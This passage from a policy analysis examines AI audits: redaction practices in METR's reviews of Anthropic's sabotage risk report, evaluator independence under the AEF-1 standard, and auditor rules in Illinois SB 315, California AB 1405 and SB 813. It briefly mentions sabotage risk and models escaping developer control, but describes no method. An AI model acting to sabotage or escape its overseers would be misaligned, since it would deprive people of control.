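| Redacted report with the auditor's comments | The visible evidence, and whether the auditor thinks the hidden parts matter | Readers must trust the auditor about the hidden parts |
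| Confidential filing with a regulator | Nothing, unless the regulator publishes it | The public depends on the regulator's skill and willingness to act |

The case for publishing a full report is strong for a hiring tool, because selection rates for men and women pose no weapons risk and the auditor can remove applicants' names. A summary written by the company is the weakest option, as HireVue's press release showed.

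Audits of frontier models contain details that nobody should publish. According to the AI Security Institute's summary, the Canadian AI safety institute favours as much transparency as possible about an evaluation's purpose and method, but would withhold hazardous biological or chemical details, hacking datasets and working jailbreaks. It also wants to keep some test material secret, because a test is no longer fair once a model has trained on its questions.

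A redacted report is much more useful when it is accompanied by comments on the redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered a report with five redactions, four of which Anthropic attributed to intellectual property and one to public safety. Readers could at least learn from these labels that most of the redactions were commercial. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, a pilot that also covered Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions except where the text noted it.

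This method doesn't cover evidence that a developer leaves out of a report altogether. With a redaction, readers can at least see that something is missing. Anthropic's February report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied heavily on unpublished tests, monitoring and the staff survey. METR did not review whether leaving these out was appropriate. To cover such omissions, the auditor would have to list the important evidence it saw, published or not, as METR did in November.

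Brundage and colleagues propose giving the public a summary or redacted version of the audit report, while the company's board, its executives and in some cases regulators see everything. A regulator with the complete report could check the redactions. For frontier models, this combination is better than any single form of publication. It still needs a regulator that reads the reports carefully, which the city department that checked New York's hiring audits did not do.

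### Who had the final say

A developer that reads a draft of the audit report can correct mistakes, and Brundage and colleagues think audits should include a structured opportunity to do so. But readers need to know whether the developer could suggest corrections, remove facts, rewrite the text or stop publication.

The September evaluation shows why. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text, which appeared in Anthropic's report on the model (METR, 2026). A reader who knows this can treat the text as a joint statement. In October, by contrast, Jurkovic and colleagues reported that Anthropic had removed nothing and that its comments had led to minor changes in wording and method but had not changed any conclusion.

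Such a statement is less reassuring where the developer holds a veto, because readers see it only on the reviews the developer allowed. In the spring, Anthropic let METR say publicly that the review was under way, which was a partial safeguard because people would eventually have noticed if no review appeared. METR also said it wanted future agreements to cover redactions only, and its description of the November terms mentions no veto.

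### What auditors should disclose about themselves

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that test AI systems, has written a standard on independence, AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, quotes and attacks its main conditions. Under the standard, the developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Evaluators must clearly disclose relevant conflicts of interest, including any stake a competitor of the developer holds in them. They also state on a checklist whether anyone working on the evaluation works for the developer or its direct competitors at the same time.

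Bak-Coleman objects mainly to the word "simultaneously", because it lets someone who left the developer last month, has just finished consulting for it or is considering a job offer from it truthfully answer no. One person who worked on METR's November assessment was discussing a job with Anthropic at the time, and the checklist recorded no simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for this, but a reader who looked only at the checklist answer would have missed it. A former OpenAI employee also joined METR and contributed to the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. The checklist for that report did not mention the earlier job.

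Rules in other fields cover past interests as well as current ones. The scientific journal *PNAS*, for example, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. A similar rule for AI evaluators would not have to exclude anyone, which matters because the field has few experts and many of them learned their skills at the companies they now examine.

Ties to competitors are less obvious but can also bias an evaluation in either direction. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, would assess it from the inside. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not prevent the assessment. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. American heart associations use a stricter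 rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines. A member with ties to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

An evaluator can refuse developers' fees and still depend on people with money in AI. METR did its September work under an unpaid agreement, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. METR discloses on its website that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to models and tokens, the units in which developers measure use. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 lets donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A donor who owns shares in a developer may never mention them to the evaluator, but readers can't judge whether the shares matter unless someone discloses them.

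A conscientious evaluator might disclose most of these ties under AEF-1's general requirement. But a careless or evasive one can answer each of the specific questions truthfully and still leave out a recent job, a pending offer or a sister who runs the company.

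## What new American laws require of AI auditors

The AI Evaluator Forum's standard binds only the organisations that choose to follow it. In 2026 two American states wrote binding rules for AI auditors. Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year, but it does not license auditors or keep a list of them. California will keep a register of auditors and bar anyone not on it from selling certain audits, but the two laws that set up this system do not require any company to be audited.

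Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. The state Senate had passed it by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the Trump administration strongly opposed any state law regulating AI developers. California and New York had already imposed safety and reporting duties on large developers, but Illinois was the first state to also require a yearly audit.

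### What Illinois auditors will check

The audit requirement in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to "large frontier developers", companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From January 2028 each must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

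The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act's requirements for frameworks. A framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, but the developer chooses what the framework says about each. Suppose a developer's framework commits it to delaying a release if the model correctly answers more than 50 of 100 questions about pathogens. If the model answers 45 correctly and the developer releases it, the developer has followed its framework. An auditor who thinks the limit should be 20 has no duty to say so, because the act calls for recommendations on how to comply, and a developer can comply with a lax limit. Privacy assessments for the Federal Trade Commission had the same weakness, since they measured companies against the companies' own goals.

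The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real power. This could be the most useful part of the audit. In the pathogen example, the auditor might learn that the head of safety wanted a limit of 20 but a product manager overruled them.

Levi and colleagues describe the audit as covering the developer's obligations under the act, but the text limits it to the section on frameworks. The duty to report a serious incident to the state within 72 hours is in another section. An auditor could therefore declare a developer compliant without checking whether it had reported every incident on time, although the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents.

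### Could a next-door neighbour do the audit?

On 13 May 2026, John Curran, the Republican leader in the Illinois Senate, told a committee that he saw nothing in Senate Bill 315 "that would prohibit my next-door neighbor" from being an auditor (Schweikert, 2026, *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*). He was right, because the text before the committee, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) of 11 May, required auditors to follow "best practices" but did not require them to know anything about AI.

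The bill's sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, filed a second *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) on 19 May. According to Schweikert, that week's changes drew on requests from the state's emergency management agency, the non-profit Secure AI, Senate Republicans and Anthropic, which the law will require to be audited. The changes tightened the rules for auditors and loosened some of the rules for developers.

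| Point | Text of 11 May | Law as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | No rule | The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier AI safety |
| Financial ties | No rule | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other |
| Payment | No rule | The fee may not depend on the result |
| Failures the report must describe | Any that the auditor identifies | "Material deviations" |
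| What officials may see on request | The report, with only the redactions that federal law requires | The report, with the same kinds of redaction as the public copy |
| First audits | 2027 | 2028 |

Someone with no relevant experience would no longer qualify as an auditor, but the act does not say how much experience is enough. A firm that was founded last year and gave a safety researcher a short contract might qualify. No official approves the auditor in advance. The developer first judges whether the auditor is competent, and a court would review that judgement only if the state's attorney general sued the developer for failing to get a proper audit.

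The act also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase borrowed from accountancy, where such standards exist. Nobody has agreed on any for auditing a frontier AI framework, which is why the trade association TechNet continued to object after the amendments.

An auditor that owns shares in the developer clearly has a financial interest in it, but the act does not say whether a $500,000 consulting contract counts. The act also does not forbid an auditor from judging its own work, assigning someone who left the developer last month, or auditing the same developer for 20 years. The audit report must name the people who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest, so readers are more likely to learn about an individual's ties than about their firm's other contracts.

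Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before 2028. This is sensible quality assurance, because a developer could find and fix gaps in its procedures. But nothing in the act prevents a developer from commissioning private trials from three firms, publishing none of the results, and hiring the most lenient firm for the compulsory audit.

### What the auditor and the public will see

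The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. This improves on voluntary arrangements, in which the developer decides how much to show. However, the act refers only to materials, not to interviews with staff, which Chiodo considered the most important part of an audit.

In return, the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises, forbid notes and copies, and impose confidentiality. Some of these restrictions are reasonable, but an auditor who cannot take notes or keep copies may later be unable to show what supported a finding. The act requires the developer to keep the full report for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterward, but does not require anyone to keep the auditor's evidence. An inspector could not reopen such an audit the way American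 inspectors reopen the audits of listed companies.

The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report and a high-level summary of the findings within 30 days after receiving the report. The act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. The developer could write a flattering summary, as HireVue did, but readers can compare it with the redacted report. The developer also risks a fine if it makes a materially misleading statement about its compliance with its framework, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable. No comparable rule applied to HireVue's press release about ORCAA's audit.

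Developers may redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as they can without revealing the protected information. The auditor does not have to say whether the redactions are justified. Anthropic's policy proposals of June 2026 went further. According to a summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the evaluator would publish a review of whether the redactions were appropriate and important, and would be largely free to publish concerns about the developer's behavior.

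In the worst of the May amendments, the Illinois General Assembly lets the developer redact the audit report before officials see it. A regulator with the full report could check whether the developer had a good reason to hide something from the public. Another part of the act exempts any unredacted audit report in the state's possession from open-records requests, so legislators seem to have expected that officials would sometimes have one. But the act gives officials no clear right to demand one.

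### Illinois penalises developers, not auditors

In Illinois, a developer that skips the audit, fails to publish the report or breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can bring a case. For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue, while the European Union's limit of 6% for large platforms would allow a fine of $30 million. The Illinois fines are probably large enough to make developers commission audits, but much too small to deter a developer from releasing a model early if it could earn hundreds of millions by doing so.

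They also give the developer a reason to want a lenient auditor. Breaking the framework violates the law, so a report that describes a material deviation gives the attorney general evidence against the company that paid for it. The auditor decides what counts as material. If a safety test finished two days after the release it was meant to inform, one auditor might report a material deviation, while another might consider it a minor delay and leave it out.

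The act has no penalty for the auditor. The lead auditor must sign to certify the results, but no Illinois official can inspect the supporting evidence or bar the auditor from future work, so a careless auditor could do another audit the next year. An auditor who lied might be liable under other laws.

Illinois requires large developers to register with its emergency management agency from January 2027 and share the cost of administering the act. This resembles the common fund that some reformers want, but the money pays for officials. Each developer still pays its own auditor. The state could collect audit fees the same way, but it would also need someone other than the developer to choose the auditors.

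### California's register of auditors

The Assembly committee lists four California bills from which legislators dropped an audit requirement. One was SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI. An early version would have required large developers to hire an auditor every year, with the results going to the attorney general. Illinois adopted a requirement close to the one California had dropped. Business groups had argued that there was no adequate framework for deciding who could conduct audits, and California then began building one.

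California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on the same day in September 2026, CIO Dive reports. AB 1405 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open a register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" must be registered. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A journalist who tests a chatbot's answers without the company's help does not seem to need to register, which would avoid one danger that critics saw in accrediting auditors.

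The law is less clear about a company's own internal audit unit. It defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses a system on behalf of a third party, but it forbids any unregistered "person" from conducting a covered audit. Read literally, the ban could stop an internal audit unit from checking whether its employer complies with California's AI laws, because the unit could not meet the independence rules for registered auditors. The legislature probably did not intend this, and the agency can issue regulations. It should do so before 2029, because the law would do harm if it discouraged companies from checking themselves.

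Registration is easy because an auditor does not have to pass an examination or show a minimum amount of experience. It gives its name and contact details, the state laws it audits under, any certificates it holds, a description of up to 500 words, and an account of its methods and the standards it follows. The agency's website must say prominently that registration is not an endorsement. The auditor must display its registration number on every advertisement for covered audits, but the law does not require the disclaimer there, so a customer who sees only the advertisement may well think the state has approved the auditor.

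### Judging one's own work and changing jobs

AB 1405 has much stricter rules on conflicts of interest than the Illinois law. An auditor may not have any financial, business, employment or other tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. It also may not evaluate anything that it "materially designed, developed, implemented, or operated" for the audited company. A firm that wrote a developer's tests for dangerous knowledge could not audit whether those tests were adequate. It might still audit the company's protection against theft, if its income from the tests was too small to affect its judgement.

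This bans self-review but does not fully separate audit from quality assurance. Carrier would bar auditors from giving the company any advice. California instead requires the report to describe, where appropriate, measures that would fix each deficiency. An auditor could therefore recommend a monitoring system in 2029 and assess it in 2030, after the company has adopted it. Whether that counts as self-review depends on how much of the design came from the auditor. Recommending "better monitoring" would probably be acceptable, but providing a detailed specification probably would not.

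The law also limits movement between auditors and the companies they examine. An auditing firm may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held a job at the audited company with material responsibility for the matter under audit. During the audit, nobody working on it may seek, negotiate or accept a job with the company. In an audit the law covers, this would rule out job talks like those Bak-Coleman criticised.

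Earlier versions of the bill went further and barred an auditor from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bans job negotiations during the audit, but an auditor can approach the company as soon as the audit ends and start work there soon after. An auditor who hopes for such a job therefore still has a reason to write a favourable report. The 12-month wait would have weakened that incentive, but it would also have made auditing less attractive to the few people who can do it, which may explain why the legislature dropped it.

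The law states that reasonable compensation for an audit is not by itself a conflict of interest. Without this clause, a strict reading of the independence rule might have outlawed every paid audit. But the clause also lets companies pay their own auditors, which critics consider the root of the problem. SB 813 and the Illinois law both forbid fees that depend on the result. AB 1405 does not mention such fees, though one would very likely count as a financial interest that impairs independence. None of the three laws stops a company from rewarding a lenient auditor by hiring it again.

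### Different rules for accountants

Licensed accountants must register too, but AB 1405 treats them as meeting its requirements on independence and report contents if they follow California's accountancy law and the ethics code and standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Their reports must still address the subjects that AB 1405 lists.

The exemption for accounting firms is reasonable in that accountants already have detailed rules on conflicts of interest, and a second set could contradict them. But the exemption is broad. It covers the requirement that an audit team have any specialist expertise the subject needs, so an accounting firm would rely on its profession's general duty of competence instead. It also covers any standards of independence or conduct that the agency adopts later. If in 2030 the agency restored the 12-month wait before an auditor could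 join the audited company, the rule would bind a specialist AI auditing firm but apparently not an accounting firm such as Deloitte.

Accountants also face a different disciplinary process. If the agency concludes that an accountant has broken the law, it notifies the accountant and the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its own procedures and reports back. The board has disciplined auditors before, but it may know little about AI. Large accounting firms already did most of the first audits under the Digital Services Act, and California's law gives them another advantage over smaller specialists, who will have to follow whatever new rules the agency writes.

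### Complaints and removal

Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct through the agency's website. The agency may investigate, and it must keep each report for as long as the auditor is registered and for ten years afterward. If an auditor commits a violation, the agency may remove it from the register and refer the case to the attorney general or another enforcement authority. Before removing an auditor, the agency must give it a chance to correct or contest the problem.

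California therefore relies on complaints, an approach that worked badly for New York's hiring law. The audited company receives the report, and the law does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state. A company that receives a lenient report is unlikely to complain, and people outside the company may never learn that the audit took place.

The best source of complaints will probably be the auditor's own staff. A junior analyst who saw a partner delete a bad test result, for example, would have evidence of the misconduct. The law, according to the text published by CalMatters, forbids auditors to stop employees from reporting such things or to punish them for it. It also requires auditors to keep the documents behind their findings for at least ten years, so investigators could examine them. Illinois has neither rule for auditors, although it protects whistleblowers at the developers.

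The ten-year rule would also allow the agency to inspect auditors routinely, as American accounting firms are inspected. The law does not require such inspections, and the only investigations it expressly authorizes are those that follow a complaint. Without routine inspections, a careless auditor who draws no complaints is unlikely to be investigated.

### SB 813 without its standards

AB 1405 governs who may sell audits of legal compliance. SB 813 covers a smaller group, the independent verification organisations (IVOs), auditors that the state designates as experts in assessing AI risks. By January 2028 the Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for choosing IVOs and procedures for suspending them. It must consider whether an applicant has enough technical experts, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the assessed party's control. An IVO may charge market rates.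 It can be suspended on the grounds that the July version listed for removing auditors, and also for lapses in cybersecurity.

The law states that companies do not have to hire an IVO or undergo a covered audit to develop or use AI in California. Because the bill's liability shield was removed, an audit can help a company in court only as one piece of relevant evidence. The Business Software Alliance (2026) feared that even this limited use would push companies to buy audits defensively, and wanted the law to say that not having an audit is not proof of fault. The pressure it describes may become the main reason companies hire IVOs.

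A more important loss from SB 813 was the commission that would have written two sets of standards, one for complying with state law and another for going well beyond it. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, supported the bill because the state would set "desired public-interest outcomes" and independent experts would verify them. Amendments on 24 August removed both the commission and the instruction to develop these standards, according to the Business Software Alliance's letter. The agency must still convene working groups to help identify existing standards, with members that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

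The enacted law keeps the private bodies of Hadfield's regulatory market but leaves out the government's limit on risk. An IVO proposes its own benchmarks and methods when it applies, and the agency judges whether they are good enough to designate it. Two IVOs could therefore accept quite different levels of risk. Each IVO must report its methods and any changes in its funding to the agency and the legislature every year, but the law does not require it to publish its findings.

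### California bills that would require audits

On 1 July 2026, according to the Assembly committee, three other bills before California's legislature would have required audits, which AB 1405 and SB 813 do not. AB 1018, then awaiting a vote in the Senate, would require developers of systems used for "consequential decisions" about people to hire independent auditors to check their compliance. The public would get a free summary of the auditor's feedback.

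AB 2023 and SB 1119, which were still moving through the legislature that day, would require operators of companion chatbots to undergo an independent audit every year. The attorney general would set professional standards for the auditors. The bills come closer than any enacted state law to what critics want, because they combine mandatory audits with public rules for auditors, but they would cover only one kind of product. The Business Software Alliance wrote on 25 August that California still had no general requirement for companies to have their AI audited.

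### How the laws compare

The last column covers the Great American AI Act, the federal draft of June 2026.

| Question | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 | Great American AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must anyone have an audit? | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | No | No | Large frontier developers, twice a year |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The developer | The audited company, from the register | The company, if it wants an IVO | The developer, from licensed IVOs |
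| Who pays? | The developer | The audited company | The company | The developer |
| Who must receive the findings? | The developer in full; officials and the public with redactions | The audited company | The law does not say | The federal standards centre |
| Who publishes them? | The developer | Nobody has to | Nobody has to | The centre, in aggregate |
| Who disciplines a bad auditor? | Nobody, under this act | The Government Operations Agency, or the accountancy board for accountants | The Government Operations Agency | The centre |

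The two states differ mainly in the first and last rows. Illinois creates demand for audits but does not supervise the auditors, while California supervises auditors whom companies may not need to hire. The second and third rows hardly vary. Critics such as Raji and colleagues wanted a regulator to choose auditors or a common fund to pay them, but no law or draft in the table provides for either.

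The two states' rules may overlap in practice. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish a framework much like the one Illinois requires, so a developer may want a single firm to check both. From 2029 that firm would have to register in California for its work on California law, and would then be subject to the ban on self-review. A developer could avoid that ban by commissioning an audit for Illinois alone.

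### Congress and the other states

The Great American AI Act would fill several gaps in the Illinois law. Auditors would have to judge whether a developer's framework was adequate, as well as whether the developer had followed it. In the earlier example, an auditor who thought the limit of 50 pathogen questions was too high would have to say so. Developers would have to give auditors timely access to staff as well as documents. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license the auditors, set their rules on conflicts of interest, receive their results, and suspend or remove those who broke the rules. It could also refer cases to the attorney general.

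The draft never became a bill in that form. Its sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act in its place in July.

Other states have mostly taken up the voluntary model. Connecticut has its pilot, and Virginia, which addressed the idea in HB 797, has ordered a study. In its letter against SB 813, TechNet also mentions Ohio's proposed HB 628 and warns that developers could face conflicting definitions of good practice.

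Illinois's emergency management agency can designate federal rules that developers may follow instead of the state's, but only if those rules also require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those Illinois requires. A federal law without an audit requirement would therefore not exempt developers from the Illinois requirement unless Congress also overrode the state's law.
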